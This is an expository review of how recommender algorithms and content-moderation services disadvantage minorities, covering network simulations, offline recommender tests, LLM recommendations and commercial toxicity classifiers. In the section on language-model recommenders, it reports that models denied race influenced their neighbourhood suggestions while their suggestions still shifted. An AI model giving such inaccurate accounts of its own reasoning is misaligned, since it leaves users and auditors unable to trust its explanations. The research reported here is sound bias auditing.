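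Node2Vec was the most balanced of the five algorithms and the only one that made popularity less concentrated over time, but it also lowered the minority's visibility when both groups were heterophilic. When both were homophilic, it added links within the minority, which helps a group's ranking but may separate it further from everyone else. Ferrara and colleagues assumed that all five algorithms make equally relevant suggestions, so a platform considering Node2Vec would want to check first that its suggestions are as relevant as the others'.

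All five algorithms also closed triangles, meaning that they linked people who already shared a contact. Researchers disagree about whether this separates groups. In the model in *Cumulative effects of triadic closure and homophily in social networks* (2018), closing triangles amplifies homophily. *On the Effect of Triadic Closure on Network Segregation* (2022) finds that it reduces segregation, both in several models and in a large citation network. The results may differ partly because the papers compare triangle closing with different alternatives. Suppose two groups are equally large and 80% of everyone's friends belong to their own group. The probability that a friend of a friend belongs to one's own group is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. Suggesting friends of friends therefore mixes the groups more than people's own choices do, but less than random suggestions would.

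### Feedback in the feed

Feeds can disadvantage a minority even if nobody gains or loses a follower. *Authenticity and exclusion* (Akpinar and Fazelpour, 2024) simulated 1,000 researchers, 20% of them in a minority, on a platform resembling Twitter. Everyone was equally interested in professional posts. Beyond those, majority users were mostly interested in a "mainstream" topic and minority users in a "marginal" one. The two topics could be, for example, music from different cultures. Users were much more likely to follow members of their own group.

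The simulated feed scored posts partly by topic and partly with a version of RealGraph, a component of the code Twitter published in 2023. RealGraph uses past interactions on any topic to predict how likely one user is to engage with another. If a majority user ignores a minority colleague's posts about music, the predicted interest in that colleague falls, and the colleague's next research post gets a lower score. The feed recommended minority users' professional posts 72% as often as those of majority users.

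Most of that gap comes from the follow network that Akpinar and Fazelpour assumed. Under their settings, a minority user has about 180 followers and a majority user about 340. A feed that picked posts at random from followed accounts would recommend minority users' posts only about 75% as often as majority users' posts. (The figure is higher than 180 ÷ 340 because minority users follow fewer accounts, so each account they follow gets more of their attention.) Only the difference between 75% and 72% is algorithmic bias. This bias grows over time, however. Akpinar and Fazelpour found that the minority's disadvantage increased with the RealGraph feed, but not with feeds that chose posts at random or by topic alone.

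The algorithm had a greater effect on who saw the posts. In the simulation, 15% of the algorithm's recommendations of minority users' professional posts went to majority users, compared with about 30% for a random feed. On the marginal topic, minority users wrote about half of all posts but only 5% of those recommended to majority users. With a random choice among followed accounts, that share would have been about 20%. Majority users therefore read about the minority's concerns mostly in posts by other majority users. Minority users with more mainstream interests reached the majority somewhat more often (a correlation of 0.14), and those with more marginal interests less often (−0.23). Akpinar and Fazelpour see this as an incentive to assimilate, though correlations this small make it a fairly weak one.

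A sceptic could object that the researchers chose the settings that produce these effects. They gave past interactions five times the weight of other factors, partly to speed up the simulation. They report that the effects persist only if that weight is large enough and the minority is small. X's current system may weight past interactions quite differently.

Morini, Pansanella and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure*, isolated another kind of feedback, in which early reactions bring a post more exposure. They simulated seven types of feed for 60 days, with 1,000 users who reacted at random to posts of equal quality. When the feed ranked all recent posts by popularity, luck alone determined which posts were seen. Fewer than 2% of them reached anyone, and about half of all creators were invisible.

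The result changed when 60% of the feed came from followed accounts, again in order of popularity. Every creator got some exposure, but creators with many connections got most of it. Morini and colleagues measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone gets the same exposure and approaches 1 if one person gets it all. It was 0.72 for this feed and 0.33 for one that showed followed accounts' newest posts first. The popularity feed's coefficient was 0.43 in a network without highly connected stars. In the network with stars, a feed that ranked posts by several signals, including recency and topic, had a coefficient of 0.42.

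In Morini and colleagues' model, collaborative filtering, which recommends what similar users liked, kept almost every post in circulation. They warn against applying this result to real platforms, because real users do not react at random, and studies of recorded behaviour have found that such methods can favour what is already popular. The model also did not include minorities or homophily. If homophily has left a minority with fewer links, a feed ranked by popularity would probably widen the gap, but this is an inference from two separate models.

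### Comparison with real networks

The models show that an algorithm can disadvantage a minority without any prejudice in its code, since none of the algorithms above used group membership. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) concludes more generally that inequality in networks can arise from how a network's structure interacts with what an algorithm optimises, as well as from biased data. Users may still be prejudiced, however. Homophily can occur because people met at the same school or workplace, or because they avoid a group they dislike, and the single number h does not distinguish the two. How much each cause contributes to real disparities is a separate question.

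The models cannot show how large the disadvantage is on a real platform. They usually treat all members of a group as alike and allow only two groups, so a person who is both Black and gay must be counted as one or the other. Several keep the follow network fixed, and Ferrara and colleagues assumed that users accept every suggestion. Changing these assumptions could make the effect larger or smaller.

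Karimi and colleagues checked parts of their model against four real networks: contacts between sex workers and clients in Brazil, an online dating site, co-authorship among computer scientists, and citations between physics articles. They estimated homophily in each and generated artificial networks to match. As the model predicted, the smaller group was over-represented among the best-connected members of the first two networks, where links ran mostly between groups. Women, who made up 22% of the computer scientists, were slightly under-represented, and articles from the smaller field of physics were much more so. This is good evidence that the mechanism operates in real networks, but the clearest disadvantage was among physics articles, and none of the four networks was divided by race or religion.

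The evidence from Espín-Noboa and colleagues' four networks is more mixed. Preferential attachment combined with homophily best explained the rankings of political blogs and of Wikipedia pages about American politicians. Preferential attachment alone did better for physics citations and for a network of retweets. The minority in the retweet network was users whom researchers had labelled hateful, so a minority in these models is not necessarily a group that deserves more visibility.

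Homophily is easy to find on platforms. *Chasm in Hegemony* (2021) looked for it in group memberships on WhatsApp and the Chinese messaging service QQ. If a minority makes up 20% of members and people mix at random, 32% (2 × 0.2 × 0.8) of the pairs who share a group should include one minority and one majority member. On both services, significantly fewer pairs were mixed than this formula predicts.

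In a field experiment on Twitter, *An Experimental Study of Structural Diversity in Social Networks* (2019) varied the accounts recommended to new users. This changed the networks of users who followed all 20 suggestions, but made little difference to those who ended up following 30 accounts, because they added choices of their own. Simulations in which everyone accepts every recommendation therefore probably overstate the algorithm's influence, at least on people's first connections.

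*Echo Chambers in the Age of Algorithms* (2024) used test accounts to audit Twitter's friend suggestions. Accounts that followed the suggestions ended up in denser networks, and followed more popular people, than test accounts that found people through social endorsement. This fits the simulations, in which suggestions linked people with shared connections and mostly favoured popular users. But the people followed through suggestions were about as popular as those followed by ordinary users in a comparison group, so the suggestions may not have favoured popular accounts any more than users do themselves. The audit compared political parties and does not show whether minority users lost followers.

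## Tests on recorded recommendation data

Researchers can also test recommenders on records of what real people watched, rated or played. They hide part of each person's history, give the recommender the rest and check how well it predicts the hidden choices. They call this an offline test because no user sees the recommendations. For example, in *Measuring and Mitigating Identity-Cue Preference Drift in LLM-based Recommender Systems*, Gan and Dong (2026) drew on the earliest 72% of each user's history, used the next 8% to adjust their method, and compared the recommendations with the last 20%.

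A simple measure of accuracy is the hit rate, the percentage of users for whom at least one hidden choice appears in a list of, say, ten recommendations. Goksu, Yilmaz and Gunduz Oguducu (2026), in *Preprocessing Choices in Fine-Tuning Data Matter*, trained a language model on film ratings and got a hit rate of 12.5%. When they wrote the film titles in a different form, the hit rate was 10.7%.

A company that looks only at the overall hit rate could easily miss a difference between groups. Suppose 90% of users belong to a majority with a hit rate of 14%, and the other 10% have a hit rate of 9%. The overall rate is then 13.5%, and it would fall only to 12.6% if the recommender never produced a hit for the minority.

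### Why a low average error can hide a large one

Developers usually train a recommender to make its average error as small as possible, which can favour the majority even if nobody intended it. Suppose 90 users want the value 1, 10 users want 0, and the system has to make the same prediction for all of them. If errors are squared, as they are in many systems, the prediction with the lowest average error is 0.9. The squared error is then 0.01 for each majority user and 0.81 for each minority user. A prediction of 0.5 would give everyone the same error, 0.25, but would raise the average from 0.09 to 0.25.

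Personalisation reduces this problem, because a system with enough data on each user can predict 1 for some and 0 for others. But it may have little useful data on people who are new, rarely use the platform or have unusual tastes. Estimates based on a few people are unreliable, so designers often blend them with the average for everyone. Gan and Dong do this when they calculate how popular an item is within a group. For a group of six users, their formula gives the group's own choices a weight of 20% and everyone's choices a weight of 80%. With the numbers above, six people who all want 0 would get a prediction of 0.72. Blending is sensible, since six people may not be typical of their group, but it makes small groups look more like the majority than they are.

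Goksu and colleagues got mixed results from balancing the training data. Balancing the examples by age narrowed some of the gaps in accuracy between age groups, with little loss of overall accuracy. Balancing them by gender reduced accuracy and improved none of the gender measures.

Sparse data also contribute to popularity bias, the tendency of recommenders to favour popular items more than their popularity justifies. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) illustrates this with a model from the streaming service Deezer and a set of Spotify playlists. The recommendations were highly concentrated, with a Gini coefficient of 0.87. Songs common in the training data got a disproportionate share, while many rare songs were never recommended. If the music a minority prefers is rare in the data, those listeners get worse recommendations and the musicians who make it get less exposure.

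Popularity also distorts the test itself. Many of the hidden choices are popular items, so a system can score well by recommending the same hits to everyone. The test therefore favors systems that serve people with mainstream tastes.

### Results by age and gender

Early studies mostly compared users by age and gender. Ekstrand, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *All The Cool Kids, How Do They Fit In?*, found differences in accuracy between demographic groups in two datasets. Larger groups sometimes got better recommendations, but not always. Group size alone is therefore a poor guide to which groups get worse recommendations, since the results may also depend on how mainstream or varied a group's tastes are.

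*Analyzing Item Popularity Bias of Music Recommender Systems* (2021) tested seven algorithms on listening histories from the music site Last.fm. Most of the algorithms intensified popularity bias for women. Those that amplified popularity less were not necessarily less accurate.

Some of these findings depend on the dataset. Children are a minority of users in most datasets, and *Impacts of Mainstream-Driven Algorithms on Recommendations for Children Across Domains* (2025) repeated an earlier study of them with more data on films, music and books. Some differences between children and other users appeared in all three domains, while others appeared in only one dataset.

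Recommenders can also affect artists by repeating listeners' preferences. *Exploring Artist Gender Bias in Music Recommendation* (2020) found that collaborative filtering could reproduce the gender bias in listening histories. But *Exploring Author Gender in Book Rating and Recommendation* (2018) points out that this does not happen with every pattern or every algorithm. Researchers therefore have to test each case.

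### Feedback and music from smaller countries

Some of the best evidence on bias by country of origin comes from research on music. Finnish listeners, for example, are a small minority on a global music service. Lesota, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Oh, Behave!*, used Last.fm data to simulate a feedback loop in which recommended songs enter users' histories and the recommender then learns from those histories. Most of the models they tested reduced the share of local music in their recommendations. In the long run, this most affected users from less represented countries, such as Finland.

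Other results are weaker or show the opposite. *The Importance of Cognitive Biases in the Recommendation Ecosystem* (2024) reports a similar simulation. American artists made 40% of the tracks but 63% of what American users listened to. After 20 rounds of feedback, 60% of the recommendations to American users were for American music, slightly less than in their own listening. In the first round, users in Germany, Brazil and Russia were recommended slightly more domestic music than they had been listening to.

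The choice of algorithm can reverse the bias a study finds. *Do Recommender Systems Promote Local Music?* (2024) re-examines an earlier study of Last.fm users, in which a neural network called NeuMF recommended less local music than people listened to, while an older method, ItemKNN, recommended more in most countries. The biases were different with data from a streaming service, and they also changed with the models' settings. The earlier study also took artists' country labels from a volunteer-run encyclopedia, which may lack entries for less popular artists and for places with few volunteers. If many Finnish artists have no label, researchers will underestimate both how much Finnish music people play and how much the system recommends.

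These studies show that feedback can reduce the share of a small country's music, but not that recommenders generally do this. They also provide little evidence about minorities within a country. A service could recommend plenty of Finnish music in Finland and still neglect music in Sámi, the language of an Indigenous minority there.

### What recorded choices leave out

Recorded choices are partly the result of earlier recommendations. Suppose a film service has never shown a lesbian viewer any lesbian films. If she hasn't found them elsewhere, they won't be among her hidden choices. A new recommender that suggests them will get no credit, even if she would have loved them, while one that repeats the old system's suggestions may score well. People who left because of poor recommendations may have too short a history to be included in the test. For both reasons, an offline test can underestimate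 how badly a system serves a minority.

Few of the standard datasets record ethnicity or sexuality. *Recommendation or Discrimination?* (2019) developed a test for bias by skin tone, but the test could not detect statistically significant bias when some skin tones were rare in the data. This is a general problem with small groups. If researchers measure a hit rate of 9% among 100 minority users, the margin of error is almost 6 percentage points either way, so the 5-point gap in the example above could be due to chance.

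Information about creators and sellers is even harder to find. *Rethinking Fairness in LLM-Based Recommender Systems* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of recommenders built on language models, reports that researchers rarely study social bias against the people who provide the items, partly because datasets seldom include their protected characteristics.

Research datasets also differ from deployed systems. MovieLens 1M, which Goksu and colleagues used, contains ratings by 6,040 people who joined a film website in 2000. A large platform today has far more data on each user and changes its recommendations as users react. Companies can test their own systems much more directly, but Pappalardo and colleagues note that companies are generally reluctant to share their data and that they restrict outsiders' access to the results of their experiments.

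### Recommenders built on language models

People increasingly ask chatbots what to watch, where to study or where to live. Researchers can test these systems for bias without demographic records by repeating a request and changing only the identity of the person asking.

In *Stereotype or Personalization?* (2024), Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues sent about 120,000 requests for university or neighbourhood recommendations to seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. Some requests stated the user's race, for example with "keep in mind, I am Black". Others implied it through dialect or by mentioning something associated with a group, such as a charity. A third set gave no indication of race. They then asked each model whether race had influenced its recommendations. The table shows the average percentage of Black residents in the neighbourhoods that four of the models recommended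 to Black users.

| Model | No identity given | Model said race had no influence | Model said race had an influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5 | 15.9 | 35.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.5 | 17.1 | 36.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 8.9 | 12.4 | 46.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11.3 | 17.8 | 46.8 |

The models mostly acknowledged an influence when the user had stated their race. Someone who says "keep in mind, I am Black" may well want that to affect the answer, so the large increases in the last column are not necessarily bias. The increases of 3 to 7 points in the middle column are harder to defend, because the models denied using race. Hints from dialect alone had small effects that were only occasionally statistically significant.

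Personalisation can limit people's choices even when they welcome it. When users said they were Black, the neighbourhoods Llama 3.1 70B recommended were home to 7.8% of the Black population of the three cities tested. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the figure was over 50%.

Kantharuban and colleagues also found that recommendations for white users were close to those for users who gave no identity. They see this as a bias in the default answer, since other users have to reveal more to get personalised results. For universities, part of the similarity may arise because most American universities have many white students, so even a list chosen without regard to race would have a high share of white students.

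In housing, such differences can have legal consequences, because the US Fair Housing Act prohibits steering, in which an agent directs buyers to different areas because of their race. Samad, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment*, asked seven models to recommend zip codes in Chicago, Houston, Los Angeles and New York, and collected 20,160 data points. When the request gave only the buyer's race, at least one model in each city steered Black buyers towards areas with more Black residents, though outside Los Angeles generally only one did. Adding the buyer's needs usually increased the number of models that steered. In Chicago, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet sent Black families to mostly Black areas on the South Side, often with low incomes and high unemployment. They mostly sent other families with the same needs to the more prosperous North Side.

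In Houston, by contrast, when the request included the buyer's needs, the models that steered Black buyers directed them away from Black areas, so a result from one city is weak evidence about another. Samad and colleagues used older models without internet access and stated the buyer's race outright, which few real buyers would do. Current chatbots connected to property listings may therefore behave differently.

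### How much of the change is due to identity

A language model may give a different list of recommendations whenever the wording of a request changes, even if the meaning stays the same. Gan and Dong measured this with GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the smaller Qwen3-8B, using film and music histories from up to 600 people per dataset. They added one sentence about the user's gender, age or both to an otherwise identical request, and separately reworded the request without mentioning identity. Their measure of change ranges from 0 for identical lists to 1 for lists with nothing in common, and gives more weight to changes near the top.

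Rewording alone produced a change of 0.45 to 0.61. The identity sentence produced a change of 0.52 to 0.64, only 0.03 to 0.08 more than rewording for the same model and dataset. But the lists also moved towards items that were especially popular in the user's demographic group, with all three models in both datasets. The evidence for stereotyping is fairly consistent, but the effect is small. A better comparison would have added an irrelevant sentence about the user, because adding a fact may change a list more than rewording does. The study also does not report whether the identity sentence made the recommendations less accurate.

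Tests without such a comparison are hard to interpret. *HALF* (2025) compared recommendation lists with and without a gender, ethnicity or age cue. For Claude 4 and GPT-4.1, the average overlap was about 0.5, meaning that about a third of the items in each list changed. *HALF* still describes these models as largely insensitive to identity, and Gan and Dong's results suggest that much of the change could be ordinary variation. OpenAI's o4-mini had an overlap of only 0.22 to 0.25 when the user was a minor, but different recommendations for a child may be appropriate. Ma and colleagues make the same point about the field as a whole, and add that many studies run each test only once and that most of the evidence is in English.

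Some differences look more like stereotypes. In *Gender and Race Bias in Consumer Product Recommendations by Large Language Models* (2026), the words that distinguished recommendations for Asian people included "facial", "cream", "tea" and "rice". Nationality can matter too. For *Where Should I Study?* (2025), Shailya, Mishra and colleagues created 360 student profiles that varied in gender, nationality and economic status, and collected over 25,000 recommendations from three small open models. The models disproportionately favoured universities in the Global North, the world's richer countries. How unfair this is depends on the benchmark, since many students from poorer countries may want to study there but be unable to afford it.

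*Who Gets Recommended?* (2025) tested three language models' recommendations of academic papers and found no significant difference in gender, race or country between the recommended authors and real authors. White authors made up a slightly smaller share of two models' recommendations than of real authors. But the benchmark was existing academia, where men predominate, so the models reproduced that imbalance even though they added no measurable bias.

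The way researchers signal identity can also change the result. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compared first names, dialect, earlier conversations and explicit labels in requests about health, salaries and law. Across 14.8 million prompts, different cues for the same group changed the answers in only partly overlapping ways, and the direction of the apparent bias could differ. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes another null result. Vohra and Ravikiran gave models job applications, loan applications and medical triage cases that differed only in the person's name, and none of their 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. The choice between asking for ratings and asking for rankings affected the results about as much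 as the names did.

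## Tests of automated moderation

Researchers can test moderation software more directly than they can test recommenders, because many moderation services will score any text that researchers send. They run posts that people have already judged hateful or harmless through a classifier (software that sorts text into categories) and count two kinds of error. The false positive rate is the percentage of harmless posts that the classifier flags (over-moderation), and the false negative rate is the percentage of hateful posts that it misses (under-moderation).

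Both error rates depend on the threshold, the score (usually between 0 and 1) at which the customer chooses to remove a post or send it to a human moderator. A published pair of error rates therefore applies to a service at one threshold, and a given platform may use a different one.

Even when a classifier's error rates are low, most of the posts it flags can be harmless, because hateful posts are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts are hateful, and the classifier mislabels 8% of the hateful posts and 8% of the harmless ones. It flags 92 hateful posts and 792 harmless ones, so about 90% of flagged posts are harmless. Test datasets usually contain about as many hateful posts as harmless ones, which hides this problem.

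### How a word becomes a sign of hate

Developers train a classifier on posts that people have labelled. The classifier gives weight to words that are more common in the posts labelled hateful, whether or not those words express hate. If most of the training posts that mention a group insult it, the classifier treats the group's name as a sign of hate. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, took sentences containing words such as "Muslim" or "Islam" from HateXplain, a research dataset of short posts, and 97% of them were labelled hateful. A classifier that had learned only this association would flag almost anything a Muslim wrote about their religion.

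A similar problem appeared in Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that scores text for toxicity. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) recount in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that the service gave "I am a gay man" a toxic score in Jigsaw's own early tests.

The way researchers collect posts adds to the skew. A random sample contains little hate, so they often search for offensive words instead. Researchers built one early Twitter dataset using 17 search terms, and a single user wrote 70% of its sexist tweets and 90% of its racist ones. A classifier trained on that dataset may have partly learned to recognise that person's style.

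The people who label the posts usually see only the text, without the author or the conversation. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in which paid workers judged whether tweets could offend anyone. For tweets in African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans, 42.5% of the answers were "yes" when workers saw only the text. The figure fell to 33.1% when they were also told the dialect, and to 30.1% when the instructions asked them to consider the author's likely race. The experiment shows that labels depend on information the classifier never receives. It doesn't prove that the lower figures are right, because about three quarters of the workers were white, and some may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced.

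Sap and colleagues also trained classifiers on two widely used datasets. The first classifier wrongly labelled 46.3% of tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of tweets in the English typical of white users. The second wrongly labelled 26.0% and 4.5% as abusive, respectively. It also labelled as normal 30.5% of the tweets in white-aligned English that annotators had marked as abusive, hateful or spam, compared with 4.2% of those in African American English. These figures take the annotators' labels as correct. If annotators wrongly marked some harmless tweets in African American English as offensive, a classifier that repeated the mistake was counted as correct, and its actual false positive rate was higher than reported.

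Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found a similar pattern with five datasets. They trained a simple classifier on each and applied it to tweets by users whose language was typical of Black or white Americans. One classifier labeled 4.9% of the Black-aligned tweets as hate speech, compared with 1.9% of the white-aligned ones. Another labeled 17.8% of the Black-aligned tweets as abusive, compared with 8.0% of the white-aligned ones. Only one of the 11 comparisons showed a significant difference in the opposite direction, for a category that the classifier almost never assigned to either group's tweets.

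Part of this gap comes from vocabulary. A reclaimed form of the n-word appeared in 2.25% of the Black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of the white-aligned ones. When Davidson and colleagues compared only tweets containing the same keyword, the gap usually shrank but did not disappear. Nobody had labelled these tweets, so the study could show a difference in flagging rates but not in error rates.

Dialect is also an imperfect proxy for race. Sap and colleagues examined tweets from people who had stated their race in a survey and found that Black users' tweets were 1.5 times as likely as white users' to be labelled offensive. When they compared tweets by dialect instead, the ratio was more than two. Black users as a group are therefore affected less than the dialect figures suggest, but those who write in African American English are affected most.

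### Five commercial services

The 2019 studies mostly tested small classifiers that the researchers had built themselves. In 2024, Hartmann and colleagues sent over five million queries to moderation services that Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Jigsaw offer to other websites. They used four English datasets. Civil Comments consists of long comments and HateXplain of short posts, and the hate in both is mostly explicit. SBIC and ToxiGen concentrate on implicit hate, which demeans a group through stereotypes, irony or hints without using slurs. Part of ToxiGen is machine-written. Each cell in the table gives the false positive rate and then the false negative rate, in per cent.

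| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 8 / 8 | 44 / 20 | 13 / 25 | 7 / 52 |
| Google Natural Language | 58 / 2 | 77 / 4 | 50 / 22 | 39 / 36 |
| Microsoft Content Moderator | 20 / 28 | 61 / 10 | 32 / 42 | 16 / 64 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17 / 26 | 41 / 9 | 9 / 53 | 6 / 54 |
| Perspective API | 3 / 21 | 42 / 21 | 22 / 55 | 1 / 75 |

(For OpenAI on ToxiGen, Hartmann and colleagues give a false negative rate of 33%, but their accuracy figure of 70.3% implies about 54%.)

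Each of the five services flagged at least 41% of the harmless posts in HateXplain and missed at least a third of the hateful sentences in ToxiGen. Perspective did much better on Civil Comments than on the other datasets, but Jigsaw, which makes Perspective, also published Civil Comments, so the result may overstate how well the service works.

Changing the threshold would fix only some of these errors. On ToxiGen, Perspective missed 75% of the hateful sentences, yet a randomly chosen hateful sentence had an 83% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A customer could have caught many more by lowering the threshold. For Google on HateXplain, the corresponding figure was 52%, barely better than chance, so no threshold would have worked well. Perspective was the only service to give its customers real guidance on choosing a threshold.

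#### Results by target group

Google's service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen sentences about Jewish people. Half of the 400 were harmless, so it flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless sentences. Across the services, Hartmann and colleagues found over-moderation of posts about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people. The services were generally most accurate on posts about women.

However, the ranking of the groups depended heavily on the dataset. Amazon's and OpenAI's services were both least accurate on posts about LGBTQIA+ people among the eight groups in Civil Comments, but most accurate on them among the six groups in HateXplain. A ranking from one dataset may therefore reflect the posts in it as much as the service.

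Hartmann and colleagues conclude that the services miss implicit hate especially when it targets LGBTQIA+ people, but their detailed results support this only in part. On ToxiGen, Microsoft's service did no better than chance at telling hateful from harmless sentences about LGBTQIA+ people, but OpenAI's did about as well on these sentences as on those about most other groups. In the same results, hate against disabled, Asian and Latino people went undetected most often. There is strong evidence that the services miss implicit hate, but the evidence on which groups this harms most is mixed.

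#### Swapping and hiding words

To isolate the effect of a group's name, Hartmann and colleagues changed only that name in each sentence, for example turning "Being gay is great" into "Being straight is great". They did this with 34 words in about 26,000 sentences built from templates and 9,000 sentences from HateXplain.

All five services gave higher average scores to sentences with words for LGBTQIA+ people than to the same sentences with words for straight people. The average difference for "gay" was 0.24. With that difference, a sentence that scores 0.40 with "straight" would score 0.64 with "gay", so a platform that flags scores above 0.5 would flag only the second version. Amazon's service also raised the scores of harmless sentences about Muslims and Jews. OpenAI's showed the least bias. Words for Latino people mostly scored lower than words for white people, which makes harmless posts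 less likely to be flagged but may also let abuse through. The tests included too few sentences about disabled people to support a conclusion.

Swapping the group's name in a sentence gives better evidence of algorithmic bias than the error rates do, because no other words change. The swap can still change what the sentence implies, but Hartmann and colleagues reduced this problem by using mostly short, plain sentences.

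The researchers then examined posts that the services had misjudged, hiding words in different combinations to calculate how much each word contributed to the score. Names of groups, such as "gay" and "jews", made the services more likely to judge harmless posts hateful. Of the 50 clusters of words that contributed most to one set of Google's false positives, 26 were names of groups. Pleasant words such as "lucky" and "health" made the services more likely to judge hateful sentences harmless. A politely worded insult to a minority is therefore less likely to be caught than a post that repeats the insult to object to it.

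Two of the researchers also read about 2,000 of the misjudged posts. Depending on the service, 6–27% of the wrongly flagged posts were neutral sentences that named a group, 6–9% were counter-speech (posts that oppose hateful statements), and up to 10% were reclaimed slurs. These percentages are shares of the errors, so they depend on how many such posts the datasets contained and do not show how likely a service is to flag a given piece of counter-speech.

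The researchers disagreed with the dataset's label, or could not decide, for 11–24% of the false positives and 19–30% of the false negatives. Some decisions counted as errors in the table may therefore be correct. The researchers did not check posts where the service and the label agreed, so they could have missed cases where both were wrong.

### From trained classifiers to written policies

Perspective, the best-known of the five services, will close after December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw will not directly help customers move to another service. It cites advances in AI and less demand for a separate tool of this kind. In 2021, Perspective handled 500 million requests a day, and its customers included the *New York Times*.

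The closure will also prevent researchers from repeating measurements of Perspective's bias. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. Jigsaw had retrained the model without announcing every change. When other researchers rescored a well-known collection of text prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, reducing the number rated toxic by 49%. A measurement of Perspective's bias therefore applies to the version in use at the time.

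Some of the replacements are language models that are given a written policy. A trained classifier learns what counts as hate from labelled examples, and changing that definition requires new labels and more training. A language model can receive the definition as text with the post, so a platform can change the rules by editing a few sentences. In *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a support thread for the forum software Discourse, one reply describes customers using a language-model feature that does the same job and can suit each community's needs.

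Written policies make the rules easier to inspect, but a model still has to interpret them. The policy for ShieldGemma, Google's moderation model, prohibits racial slurs and permits positive references to a protected group. It leaves unclear whether a Black user may greet a friend with a reclaimed slur. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues add that this approach lets whoever writes the prompt define hate, and that prompts are no better documented than the old models were. Other replacements do not allow users to write their own definitions. OpenAI's moderation service, for example, has 13 fixed categories.

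The new models may also have inherited some of Perspective's errors. Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind have used Perspective to remove toxic text from their language models' training data. Because Perspective flags African American English, reclaimed slurs and posts about LGBTQIA+ people too often, this filtering removes more of those communities' writing. A model trained on less text in a dialect may well be worse at moderating posts written in it.

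### Reclaimed slurs

Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, collected 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs: the n-word, an anti-gay slur and the b-word, an insult to women. They recruited 21 people from the targeted communities, through networks such as Black in AI and Queer in AI, to label the posts. The annotators first assumed that the post's author belonged to the targeted group and judged whether the slur was reclaimed. They also said whether they would want a moderation system to report the post if the author belonged to the group, and if the author did not.

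For posts containing the n-word, Perspective's scores differed from the share of annotators who wanted the post reported by an average of 0.42 when the annotators assumed the author was Black, and by 0.14 when they assumed the author was not. In effect, the service scored every post as if its author were not Black. It gave every post containing the word a score of at least 0.40. It also gave a high score to a post about smoking that used an anti-gay slur in its British slang sense of "cigarette".

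Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested eight possible successors on the same 300 posts, with Perspective as the baseline. Four were general-purpose language models: GPT-4o, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and a small model trained on WildChat, a collection of conversations. The other four were moderation systems: OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard. Chance and Chang treated the annotators' majority view as correct and measured agreement with it using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

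Across all three slurs, kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a system that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right that often. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation beat this, and only after Chance and Chang added definitions to the prompt. WildGuard did worst, flagging every reclaimed use and almost every derogatory one.

Systems built for moderation did not consistently do better than general-purpose models. ShieldGemma did better than Gemma 2, the general model from which Google developed it, but WildGuard did worse than its general-purpose counterpart. GPT-4o did slightly better than Omni-Moderation, and the two Llama models performed about the same. Whether a platform removes a reclaimed slur may therefore depend largely on which product it uses.

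Chance and Chang also conclude that the systems fail most on language reclaimed by Black communities, but this is hard to establish because the annotators disagreed about reclamation. The table compares how well the annotators agreed with each other, on a similar scale where 0 means chance agreement, with how well the systems agreed with the majority.

| Slur | Agreement among annotators | Systems' agreement with the majority |
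|---|---|---|
| b-word | 0.21 | Highest of the three |
| Anti-gay slur | 0.10 | Positive or negative, depending on the model family |
| n-word | −0.03 | Nearly all negative, 0.04 at best |

The systems did worst where the annotators agreed least. For the n-word, the annotators agreed no better than chance, so the majority view was an unreliable standard and even a very good system might have scored near zero. The evidence of over-flagging is stronger because it depends less on the labels. WildGuard flagged nearly everything, and Llama Guard 3 flagged reclaimed uses of the n-word and the anti-gay slur at high rates.

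#### Adding definitions to the prompt

Both prompts were instructions to classify a slur as reclaimed or derogatory, but only the second defined those terms. Chance and Chang compared the results using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when a system finds more of the reclaimed uses and lower when it labels more derogatory uses as reclaimed. With the definitions, F1 rose by 0.11 to 0.27 for GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation, Gemma 2 and ShieldGemma, but fell for Llama 3 and the WildChat model.

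Models with better scores were not always better at telling reclaimed uses from derogatory ones. When Chance and Chang added a statement to ShieldGemma's policy that reclaimed language is not a violation, the estimated probability of a violation fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed uses, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. For the n-word, the two reductions were almost equal, at 0.15 and 0.13. The amendment mainly made the model more lenient, which reduces over-moderation but risks letting more abuse through. The models that explained their answers tended to repeat the wording of the definitions, whichever answer they gave.

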